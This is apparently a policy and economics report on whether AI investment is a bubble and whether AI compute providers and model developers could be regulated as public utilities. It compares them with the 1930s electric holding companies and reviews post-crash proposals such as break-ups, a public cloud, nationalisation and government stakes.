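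This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the hyperscalers have many other customers and also use AI in their own products. But OpenAI's revenue was no higher in November than in September, and it will have to grow a great deal for the contracts to pay off.

The BIS argues that the companies may overspend even if each behaves sensibly. Suppose four companies believe that only one of them will dominate AI, and that winning is worth $1 trillion. Each spends $300 billion, which looks worthwhile if it thinks its chance of winning is better than 30 per cent. But together they have spent $1.2 trillion to win $1 trillion. The winner gains $700 billion, and the other three lose $900 billion between them. In a BIS model of this kind of contest, the industry's total gain shrinks as the companies spend more, and can become negative if AI disappoints.

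The BIS also compares AI with earlier booms in canals, railways, electricity in the late 1920s, and the internet. Each followed a real technological breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended in a recession. But the BIS chose booms that had ended badly, so we cannot use the comparison to estimate how often a boom of this size ends well.

### The case that it is not

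The best evidence against a bubble is that customers want more computing power than the industry can supply, whereas the telecom companies of the late 1990s had more capacity than customers wanted. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes the strong cloud growth that Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in October as demand for AI surged. In November Nvidia raised its forecast for 2027. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries from other companies.

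Circular deals help pay for some of this demand, so it is less independent than it looks. A shortage can also lead to overbuilding, because companies sign long contracts to secure chips. Still, growth at Alphabet and Microsoft is better evidence of demand than growth at a neocloud, because those two companies sell to a very wide range of businesses.

The hyperscalers' finances are another reason to be less worried. In the earlier pyramid example, a fall of about 8 per cent in the power company's revenue left the top company unable to cover its bond interest. Google and Meta could lose everything they have spent on AI this year and still have their advertising businesses. In January Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the financial system moderate, and noted that AI investment in the United States was about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025. The rise in technology investment during the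 internet boom was about twice as large, and the property boom in 1980s Japan was more than five times as large.

These figures are now out of date. If AI investment in the United States has grown as fast as the four hyperscalers' spending, it is already close to the size of the internet boom. The argument based on the hyperscalers' cash has held up better, although it does not apply to neoclouds or to developers that have no other business.

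AI also seems to be useful to the people who pay for it. The BIS reports that in studies of particular tasks, such as programming and customer support, AI often cuts the time needed by 20 to 50 per cent. It estimates a much smaller gain for the whole economy, less than 1 per cent a year of extra productivity growth, because companies take time to reorganise their work.

Finally, the change in lenders' mood could reverse. Applied Digital, which builds data centres for CoreWeave, borrowed at 10 per cent in November 2025 and at 7 per cent in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Lenders were worried, then relaxed, then worried again by October. These swings suggest that bond prices in any one month are weak evidence about whether AI will pay off over ten years.

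### What a crash would cost

Even if AI is a bubble, the harm from its bursting might be limited. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to American economic growth over about three years. They note that this may overstate the gain, because some of the equipment is imported. If construction stopped, foreign suppliers would bear part of the loss.

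But the loss could be larger than the gain. Households now keep more of their wealth in shares than they did before the internet crash, and a fall in share prices would lead many of them to spend less. Lenders that lost money on neoclouds might also lend less to other companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth was on average more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after earlier investment booms than during them. The biggest slowdown followed the internet boom, even though that boom was small compared with the others.

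The holding companies failed in the Depression even though the industry's revenue fell only slightly, because their fixed payments left no room for a small shortfall. Similarly, strong demand for AI would not save a neocloud that has to refinance its debt at 15 per cent, or a developer that has committed to buy more computing power than it can sell.

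## Could compute providers or model developers become regulated utilities?

Compute providers look more like the electric companies of 1932 than model developers do, but customers of either group rarely have to buy from a single supplier. Of the seven conditions, dependence on a single supplier seems to have mattered most in past crashes. Most of the other six are at least partly in place, so an AI crash could well produce new laws without turning AI companies into utilities.

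### Who depends on one supplier?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Market | Largest suppliers | Index |
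| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | One company, 86% | 7,400 or more |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,300 |
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | Largest developer, 19% | About 1,150 |
| Models, by revenue | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,800 |

The chip and usage figures come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The third-quarter 2026 cloud shares come from Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, took the revenue shares from a 2025 study of business customers.

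The two rows for models differ because they measure different things. A few developers earn most of what businesses spend on models, while cheaper models account for a large share of usage on OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each request to whichever model the customer picks, so it attracts people who switch easily and care about price.

The chip market is by far the most concentrated, but a chip is a product rather than a service, so a buyer owns it and can keep using it whatever the maker charges later. The tightest bottlenecks are further back in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and no American commission could regulate its prices directly.

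Model customers have alternatives partly because of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained settings so that anyone with enough chips can run them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) describes how quickly these models spread. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, compared with $60 for the preview version of o1. By July 2026 the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 23 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, down from 64 per cent in January 2025. Their usage grew almost fortyfold over that period, but total traffic grew even faster.

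Prices for the most capable models have fallen much less. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July 2026. But GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored about five points below the best closed model on a widely used index, cost $4.40.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect followers to stay close behind the leading developers. A developer has to multiply its computing power to gain each further step in ability. If every tenfold increase in spending buys one step, a developer that spends $100 million is only one step behind a developer that spends $1 billion. Training methods also keep improving, so the same ability costs less each year. They estimate that a follower can match the best model about six months later, for a fraction of the cost.

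Some of these savings may not last. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its base model left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts later doubted the company's claims. Followers may also be copying the leaders. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with its models. If the leaders learn to block this, the gap could widen, though Taboga thinks it is still unclear how much copying helps.

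A business that changes AI supplier may also have to rebuild its connections to other software, its access permissions and the tests it has tuned to one model. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that business users complain about this. Still, some AI customers can switch, whereas a household in 1932 had no other power lines to move to. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

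Cloud customers are probably more tied to their providers, because many keep years of data with one provider and build their software on its tools. Amazon has led the cloud market for well over a decade. But its share fell by three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, when CoreWeave, Anthropic and SpaceX each had 2 or 3 per cent of the market.

### Is a data centre like a local wire?

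A data centre is not much like a local wire. A second data centre adds useful capacity, whereas the second electric network in the earlier example only doubled the fixed cost of serving the same streets. Suppose each data centre costs $10 billion and can serve 10 million people. Serving 100 million people takes ten of them and $100 billion, whether one company owns them all or ten companies own one each. Data centres can also be hundreds of miles from their customers, so suppliers in different places can compete for the same business.

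Large owners still have advantages because they buy chips more cheaply and can keep their machines busier by serving customers whose demand peaks at different times, as Insull did with offices and streetcars. But these savings are much smaller than the cost of a duplicate network. In this respect, a data centre resembles a power station. The United States opened power generation to competition from 1978, while local wires remained monopolies.

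Models are closer to a natural monopoly in their costs, because training is a fixed cost and the finished model can be copied for almost nothing. If five developers each spend $1 billion training similar models, $4 billion of that spending is, in a sense, duplication. However, every answer also uses computing power, so total costs rise with use. The models also differ in speed, style and the kinds of input they accept, and competition among developers has improved them quickly. Model developers therefore do not meet the condition that customers depend on one supplier, and compute providers meet it only in part.

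### Savers, gaps and inquiries

Many small savers would lose money if compute providers or model developers failed. Ramzanali points out that seven large technology companies make up about 35 per cent of the American stock market, and savers also lend to AI companies through private credit funds. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reported concern about how three share offerings worth more than $1 trillion each might affect pension funds. Anthropic's listing makes direct losses more likely because people who use its models can now buy its shares.

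Ramzanali writes that no federal agency has the authority or resources to administer utility-style rules for AI. State commissions regulate the power companies that supply data centres but not the data centres themselves.

Current inquiries cover only part of the question of utility regulation. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission's 1928 inquiry had studied how the electric groups raised money and charged their own subsidiaries. Its 2025 study of partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, which Akimitsu mentions, is a closer match and looked at access to computing power. Ramzanali has published a detailed programme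 of proposed remedies, but it is not a draft law.

### A model that lawmakers could copy

In 1935 Congress could build on nearly three decades of state rate-of-return regulation. Applying that formula to AI would require assets whose value changes slowly and a unit of service that is the same from every supplier.

Compute providers have a fairly good unit for setting rates, an hour's use of a particular chip, but their assets lose value quickly. For $100 million of chips, assuming a life of four years instead of five adds $5 million to yearly depreciation. Cutting the allowed return from 8 to 5 per cent would save customers only $3 million in the first year. A commission would therefore have to focus on how soon chips go out of date, which the companies would know more about than the commission.

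Models lose value even faster. According to *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the median text model stays in service for 16 months. Developers typically give final notice of a model's retirement 11 months after release, when it has already earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue. A commission that took a year to review the price would finish after most customers had moved on. It would also have to decide whether failed experiments count as invested capital. Like the power companies, developers could raise their allowed profit by overspending.

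The token is not a good unit of service either. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, cost 40 per cent less per input token than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 50 per cent less per output token. But Kimi K3 tends to write longer answers, and Taboga reports that running the same set of tests with it cost only 29 per cent less. A developer could comply with a price cap per token and still charge more for each task by making its model write longer answers.

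AI service is much harder to check than a kilowatt-hour, because the same model can perform differently from one provider to the next. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models offered by several providers. One provider's version answered factual questions almost normally but failed badly on multi-step reasoning problems, and higher prices did not reliably mean better quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends measuring each combination of provider, model, task and time.

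These difficulties concern price control. A rule requiring a company to serve all customers on equal terms does not depend on an estimate of its assets, and Ramzanali proposes such rules for models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) explains how an AI company that sells both a model and its own applications could gain by giving rival applications worse access to the model. Its calculations assume one dominant supplier, but business customers had three major suppliers in April 2026, so the danger is probably smaller than calculated.

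Equal-treatment rules have a long history. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* compares cloud companies with the railways, which made secret deals with favoured customers until regulation forced them to be more open about their rates. An equal-treatment rule would still need enforcement, because a company can slow down a rival's service without changing any published price.

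### Political power and survival

President Trump's term runs until January 2029. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) say his administration openly sides with the AI industry, and they think the Democrats went into the November 2026 elections without a compelling plan for AI. AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on those elections. If 1932 is a guide, a strong law is more likely after a crash that helps change the government.

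Local voters have been much clearer about data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026. *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents pointed to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Phenomenal World reports that 65 per cent of Americans oppose new data centres in their community.

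These votes were about construction near people's homes, not the price of AI or who may own it. But they could push the industry to favor state or federal regulation, as the threat of city ownership pushed Insull's generation to favor state regulation. A company that faces dozens of local restrictions may prefer one set of rules, and would probably try to help write them.

The last condition is whether the service would survive its owners' failure. A bankrupt compute provider's data centres could keep running under new owners if a court moved quickly enough. A model is a file that a buyer could copy, but running it takes chips and staff. Moonshot paused new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked enough computing capacity. Customers of a failed developer would probably move to another one, which would give Congress little reason to take over the failed company's business.

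| Condition | Compute providers | Model developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers depend on one supplier | Partly, because moving is costly | No, close rivals exist |
| Many small savers lose money | Yes, mostly through funds | Yes, mostly through funds |
| The abuse sits in a gap between regulators | Yes | Yes |
| An inquiry and a drafted remedy exist | Partly | Partly, though the inquiry is about consumer protection |
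| Lawmakers can copy a working model | Partly, but chips age fast | Only for equal-treatment rules |
| Political power changes hands | Not yet | Not yet |
| The service survives its owners' failure | Yes, if courts act quickly | Partly, and customers can move |

### Should they be utilities anyway?

The seven conditions help to judge what Congress might do after a crash. Advocates of utility status make a case for what Congress should do, and they do not think a business has to be a natural monopoly to qualify as a utility.

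Sitaraman (2026) writes in *AI as a Public Utility* that American law has never had a fixed checklist for what counts as a public utility. Legislators compared new businesses with those they already regulated, which once included blacksmiths, slaughterhouses and insurers. Usually, other activities depended on the service and something limited competition. Ramzanali finds these features in chips, cloud computing and models, since all three are means to other ends, a few companies dominate each, and entry is expensive. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* compares AI models with electric infrastructure and argues that the dangers to safety and jobs are too large to treat as a narrow technology issue.

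This is a good argument that Congress could regulate AI companies if it wanted to, as Illinois did with grain warehouses. It is less helpful for distinguishing them from other big businesses. McNish (2026) uses stricter tests for natural-monopoly regulation, including whether suppliers' products are much alike and whether the company has kept its position long enough. Amazon's cloud business does fairly well on the second test, while model developers do badly on both.

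In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that size itself is the problem, because a democracy has to be able to regulate the companies it is responsible for. Since the largest technology companies operate across borders, she wants treaties to regulate them. The *Attleboro* ruling exposed a similar problem in 1927, when neither state could control the price of power that crossed their border. Congress could step in then, but no government has worldwide authority. Under Bryson's proposal, countries in the treaty would share tax revenue from the companies and penalise those that broke the rules. This might work if enough rich countries joined.

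Sceptics worry most about innovation. Goldstein and Salib compare a developer's temporary lead to a patent. Companies spend heavily on training because they expect some profitable months before rivals catch up. If a commission removed that profit, customers might eventually get worse models at higher prices. Sceptics can also point to Lyon and Wilson's finding that electric companies added capacity more slowly under commissions. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue, by contrast, that important parts of the industry are stable enough to regulate, and that the current concentration may hold back companies that build on AI. The two sides are partly discussing different rules, since price control would reduce the developers' reward, while equal access would mainly help the companies that use their models.

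Another objection is that regulation would protect the leading AI companies. The R Street article cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who says that AI incumbents often write the rules that govern them. From the other side of politics, Noah (2026) warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". He may have meant only that people would buy AI as they buy electricity, but Insull's career is a reason to check what a company would gain from regulation. A licence that shut out open-weight models would remove the competition that now holds prices down.

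Sitaraman replies that utility law has often both helped companies and limited their abuses. The history of the state commissions partly supports him, but the result depended on the details of each law.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several suppliers, near-commodity prices and most of the benefit going to users. There would then be little need for price regulation. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, suggests that price may matter less. Models that cost 10 per cent less had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and closed models kept their pricing power for important work. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it is weak evidence of how customers would respond if one developer raised its price. The later fall in closed models' share suggests that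 many customers care about cost.

Another criticism, from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, is that utility law mainly secures access to a service, so it is poorly suited to harms that come from how AI companies build their systems and where they get their data.

### Data centres as electricity customers

Data centres already come under utility law as large customers of power companies. If their owners fail, households that have never used AI could have to pay part of the cost.

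Klaus and MacCarthy (2025) describe in *Boom or bust* how power companies are building gas plants that typically run for thirty years to supply data centres whose contracts last ten or fifteen. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a plant for one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over thirty years. When a fifteen-year contract ends, $1.5 billion is still unpaid, and if the customer goes bankrupt after five years, $2.5 billion is. Other customers have to pay the rest unless the company finds another buyer for the power or the state commission makes its shareholders take the loss. In the bankruptcy case, they would owe $300 million in the next year, made up of $100 million of the plant's cost and an 8 per cent return on the unpaid balance. Split among 2 million customers, that is $150 each.

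It is less clear that data centres have raised bills so far. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, suggested that the power industry had spare capacity between 2019 and 2024, so new large customers helped spread its fixed costs. Klaus and MacCarthy reply that this cannot continue as demand grows, and one of the study's authors agreed that power companies were running short of capacity. Both effects follow from Insull's arithmetic, because new customers lower the average cost while existing plant is idle and raise it once the company has to build plant that costs more than the old. Phenomenal World reports that average bills in Pennsylvania, where data centres have spread quickly, rose 13 per cent in one year, though this was probably due in part to fuel costs.

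Several states have begun to protect other electricity customers from the cost of serving very large users. Ohio's commission approved a tariff under which very large data centres must sign ten-year contracts and pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, up from 60 per cent. Texas requires new large users to pay for the infrastructure they need. In March 2026 the White House announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and a House committee later advanced a bill with a similar name.

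A minimum payment protects households only if the company that owes it can pay. Phenomenal World points out that most hyperscalers sign power contracts through special-purpose vehicles, which may have few assets of their own. Klaus and MacCarthy suggest making data centres pay for the infrastructure in advance, which would protect households even if the customer later failed.

*AI's power hunger is turning electric utilities into Wall Street growth stocks* (Harrison, 2026) describes how investors now value power companies for their expected growth. In 2026 NextEra agreed to buy Dominion Energy for about $67 billion in stock, which would create a utility stretching from Florida to Virginia's data centres. The 1935 Act's limit of one integrated system could well have prevented the purchase, but Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

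## What settlements have been proposed for AI after a crash?

The most detailed plan for AI after a crash would break up the largest technology companies, much as Congress broke up banks and power companies in the 1930s. Other writers want the government to take over failed model developers, or to promise now that it will not rescue them. President Trump has talked about giving the public a share in AI companies. If Congress did nothing, courts would sell the failed companies' assets, probably to the largest cloud companies.

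| Outcome | Nearest 1930s counterpart | Who would have to act | Does it need a crash? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split models from data centres, with equal-access rules | The break-up laws of 1933 and 1935 | Congress | No, but it may need one to pass |
| Public cloud | Tennessee Valley Authority | Congress and the national laboratories | Yes, to buy data centres cheaply |
| Nationalised developers | Tennessee Valley Authority | Congress | Yes |
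| No rescues | The failure of Insull's companies | Congress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve | No, the promise has to come first |
| Government shares | Federal purchases of bank stock | The president and the companies, plus Congress if it costs money | Only if the shares pay for a rescue |
| Ordinary bankruptcy | The receivership of Middle West Utilities | Creditors and judges | It needs failures, but not a general crash |

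### Splitting models from machines

Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, published his break-up plan in March 2026. Under its main rule, a company that develops AI models, or software that uses them, could not own the physical systems behind them, such as data centres, chip design and power generation. The company could still rent computing power under an ordinary contract.

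He takes the idea from the Glass-Steagall Act, four sections of the Banking Act of 1933 that separated ordinary banks from those that dealt in securities. J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split in two, which created Morgan Stanley. Ramzanali gives examples of how his own rule would work:

- **Alphabet** would keep Google's software and sell its cloud business, including the data centres and chip design.
- **Microsoft** would spin off Azure, its cloud business.
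- **Amazon** would become two companies. The cloud company would keep the data centres and chips but give up its shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The online shop could keep Amazon's own Nova Act model.
- **Nvidia** would sell its dozens of investments in model developers and application companies.
- **OpenAI** would leave joint ventures that build data centres, such as Stargate, and sell its stakes in CoreWeave and the chip maker AMD.
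- **SpaceX** would undo its merger with the developer xAI or give up its planned data centres in space.

Meta is not on the list, but it trains models and builds data centres, so the rule would presumably apply to it too.

Shareholders would not necessarily lose from a split like this, because a company could give them shares in both halves, as many electric holding companies did in the 1940s. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali says that many people in finance already want to separate Amazon's retail business from its cloud business because investors value the two so differently.

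The purpose is to make investment more cautious. At present, profits from search or shopping can pay for data centres that outside investors might refuse to fund, and excitement about models encourages companies to build more of them. An independent cloud company would have less reason to subsidise a developer and more reason to worry if one customer ordered too much.

But the weakest companies are already separate. CoreWeave rents out chips and has no search or retail business to support it, which is one reason its lenders are nervous. Google's cloud business is safer because it is backed by advertising profits. After a split, it would have to borrow more or build less. Building less is part of what Ramzanali wants, but the resulting companies would not necessarily be sturdier.

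Ramzanali's rules on financing deal with the debt more directly. If circular financing helped cause the crash, Congress would ban suppliers from buying shares in their customers. Companies would also have to disclose the financing of every data centre, some of which they now keep off their balance sheets. For example, a special-purpose vehicle set up with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital borrowed the money for Meta's largest project, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, against Meta's promise to use the site. Neither the data centre nor the debt appears on Meta's balance sheet. Ramzanali cites an estimate that such vehicles hold at least $120 billion of technology companies' off-balance-sheet debt. These disclosure rules would extend the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, and they would be useful even if no one broke up the companies.

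Ramzanali also cites IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers in 1969 while it faced antitrust suits. He credits this with starting the modern software industry. The Justice Department also sought to break up IBM, but it dropped its case after thirteen years and IBM remained one company. The example therefore supports making companies sell their products separately more than it supports breaking them up.

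### Equal access and identity checks

Ramzanali's other rules would require the separated model developers, cloud companies and chip makers to serve customers on equal terms. The companies would also have to make their products interoperable, meaning able to work with competitors' products, so that customers could switch more easily. For Nvidia, the interoperability rule would cover CUDA, the software programmers use to run its chips.

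The equal-terms rule resembles the common-carrier rule for power lines that Congress dropped from the 1935 bill. Ramzanali mentions rate-of-return regulation as a traditional tool but leaves it out of his suggestions for models, cloud computing and chips. Without it, a regulator would not have to decide how fast chips lose value.

Cloud companies would also have to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and accept limits on foreign ownership. The 1935 law had no similar identity checks because power companies already knew whose homes they supplied, while a cloud company may know only a customer's email address and payment card.

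A new agency would enforce all this, as the SEC enforced the 1935 law, and members of both parties have introduced bills to create a digital regulator. But the agency would start without the engineers and accountants it needed, and AI companies could outbid it for them. State commissions had the same trouble with the electric companies.

### A public cloud

Ramzanali expects some neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles to go bankrupt in a crash, and courts might then auction their data centres at a steep discount. He wants the government to buy some of these data centres and run a public cloud. He compares this with the Tennessee Valley Authority, which sold public power alongside private companies.

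Much of the organisation needed already exists. The Department of Energy's national laboratories run large computers, and the National Science Foundation has a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, that gives researchers computing time. Congress would have to let the laboratories bid, and Ramzanali warns that their bids should not push up the price.

A bargain price would cover only a small part of the cost of owning a data centre. For example, the government might pay $30 million for a data centre that originally cost $100 million, including $75 million for computing equipment. If it replaced the equipment every five years at the same cost, it would spend an average of $15 million a year on replacements, matching the purchase price in two years. The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams lasted for decades, so it could spread its costs over a much longer period.

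The government would also have to move quickly, because chips age fast and Congress could easily take a year to pass a law and fund it. By then a private bidder would probably have bought the best sites. For the public cloud to work, Congress would have to authorise the purchases before the crash.

### Would Congress do it?

Congress could pass nearly all of Ramzanali's rules now, but he is counting on a crash because he has drafted many technology bills that never passed. He told Hendrix that "politics change drastically during a crisis". His best evidence is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency of this kind before the 2008 crisis, and Congress created it in 2010. Many larger ideas, such as banking at post offices, came up about five years after the crisis, when it was too late. By April he had heard from staff in both chambers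 of Congress and was about to host an event with Warren, now a senator.

But the bureau was a single agency, and Ramzanali's programme contains many measures. It also includes a federal jobs scheme for unemployed programmers, modelled on the Works Progress Administration of 1935, and a ban on advertising based on personal data. If Congress followed the pattern of 2002, it would probably adopt the disclosure rules without breaking up the companies.

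The November 2026 elections slightly improved the chances of a break-up law, though Trump could still veto one. A new Democratic majority takes its seats in Congress in January 2027, according to *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026).

### Nationalising the developers

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a more drastic remedy in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should take over both companies and split each in two. One part would develop models and products under the supervision of Congress, like a national laboratory. The other would run the computers like a public water or power utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on its prices.

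Their argument for public ownership is that AI companies may never earn a good return, because models go out of date within months and have cheap rivals, even though huge numbers of people find the products useful. Public owners could also stop paying for several similar training runs at once, refuse advertising, and use only licensed data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

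The United States built public power alongside private companies instead of nationalising Insull's companies. Schneier and Sanders want the government to go further and take over the leading AI companies.

The government might not get much from a failed AI developer. Models age quickly and developers rent most of their computers, so a developer's most valuable asset is its staff, who can leave. Schneier and Sanders would cut staff pay to civil-service levels and accept that some people would go elsewhere. That is fair to taxpayers, but if Google or Meta survived the crash, they could hire the best researchers within weeks. The utility half would also need data centres, so the government would have to buy some, as in Ramzanali's public cloud, or rent them from the cloud companies the developer had used.

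Several readers of Schneier's blog also said they did not trust the present administration to run AI for the public good, and one asked why a government with a $1.9 trillion deficit should buy companies that private bidders would want anyway. Schneier and Sanders answer the first objection with "democratic oversight", meaning mostly supervision by Congress. This answer is weak while Congress and the president belong to the same party, but it would be somewhat stronger from January.

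This proposal depends on a crash more than the others do. Schneier and Sanders say they would act only if the market rejected the companies. Investors have not done so yet, as Anthropic's public offering in November showed.

### Refusing rescues in advance

Opponents of bailouts want the government to commit to refusing them before anyone asks for help. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands from the big technology companies.

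An early promise not to rescue lenders could reduce the damage by making risky borrowing more expensive. If a neocloud has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting in a given year, and its lenders would then lose 40 per cent of their money, they expect to lose 4 cents on each dollar a year and add about 4 percentage points to the interest rate. If they see an even chance that the government would cover their losses, they expect to lose only 2 cents and charge 2 points less. On $10 billion of debt this saves the neocloud $200 million a year, so it borrows more. If the lenders believed the promise, they would charge the full 4 points.

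Lenders have some reason to hope for government support. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief said she hoped the government might guarantee loans for data centres and chips, though OpenAI retreated from the comment and the White House rejected the idea. Ramzanali also cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of how the industry would pay for its data centres. After counting every private source of money, the bank's analysts were still $1.4 trillion short, and they assigned that gap to "Alternative Capital/Government".

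Rescues don't always involve a cheque. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block, who divided bailouts into overt ones, such as cash and loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as tax relief, looser rules and protection from competitors. They argue that a covert bailout has already begun:

- In the summer of 2026 the SEC exempted some data-centre debt from important rules on packaging loans for sale to investors.
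- On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.
- The following week the Senate passed a bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, that would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law. It is now before the House.

This definition is very broad. A bill that speeds up permits helps anyone who wants to build, and supporters could want it whether or not AI companies were in trouble. If every favourable rule counts as a bailout, no one can keep a promise not to bail anyone out, or even check whether it has been kept. The SEC's exemption is a better example because, although it gives no money to a failing company, it makes it easier to spread risky loans among more investors, who would then have a reason to ask for help.

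People might also not believe the promise. Silicon Valley Bank was not on Dodd-Frank's list of the financial companies whose failure would be most dangerous, but the government stepped in anyway when the bank failed in 2023. In 1932, the government let Insull's speculative holding companies fail. But two months after Middle West Utilities failed, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a new federal lender, lent $90 million to Charles Dawes's Chicago bank, which had lent heavily to Insull.

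Ramzanali argues that AI companies have a much weaker claim to a rescue than banks, because a bank run threatens ordinary people's deposits and there is "no such thing as a bank run on an OpenAI or an Anthropic". He is right about the developers, but his argument is less certain for pension funds and insurers that have lent to data centres. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI shares would still bear some of the risk of a downturn. That would make it hard for a president to do nothing.

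The promise might last longer if it were popular. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) aim *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* at Democrats. They write that the Obama administration suffered for years because voters believed it had rescued bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. They think the party could win a lasting majority by refusing to help the AI industry.

### Government shares

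Trump has proposed public ownership of AI shares as a way to share profits, not as a rescue. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the public could be partners in the AI revolution and said, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible companies. Later that month he said of the American people, "It would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

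The proposals were still vague. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that the leading AI companies each give the government a 5 per cent stake. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50 per cent. At OpenAI's reported value of $850 billion, a 5 per cent stake would have been worth $42.5 billion and a 50 per cent stake $425 billion.

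Trump's government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies. A company could presumably donate shares. Taking them without its consent would need an act of Congress, and probably compensation.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in early July that Anthropic had stayed out of these talks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he was "uncomfortable" with private companies building AI. He favored some form of joint governance and did not want the government to have sole control, according to Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026). His proposal is about who makes decisions, not about saving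 a company from its creditors.

Neither Trump nor Amodei seems to have proposed a rescue in exchange for shares. Commentators linked rescues to government stakes when AI shares fell in the autumn. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objected on 1 November that government stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. Ramzanali comes closer than Trump or Amodei to proposing a rescue in exchange for shares. He opposes a bailout, but says that if the government does help companies, it should get something for the public in return, such as shares.

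A donated share costs taxpayers nothing, so they can only gain from it, but they can lose money in a rescue. The government might put $20 billion into a company whose value had fallen to $20 billion, and would then own half of it. If the company recovered to $200 billion, the public's half would be worth $100 billion, but if it failed, the public would lose the whole $20 billion. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation took this kind of risk from 1933, when it began buying preferred stock in thousands of banks.

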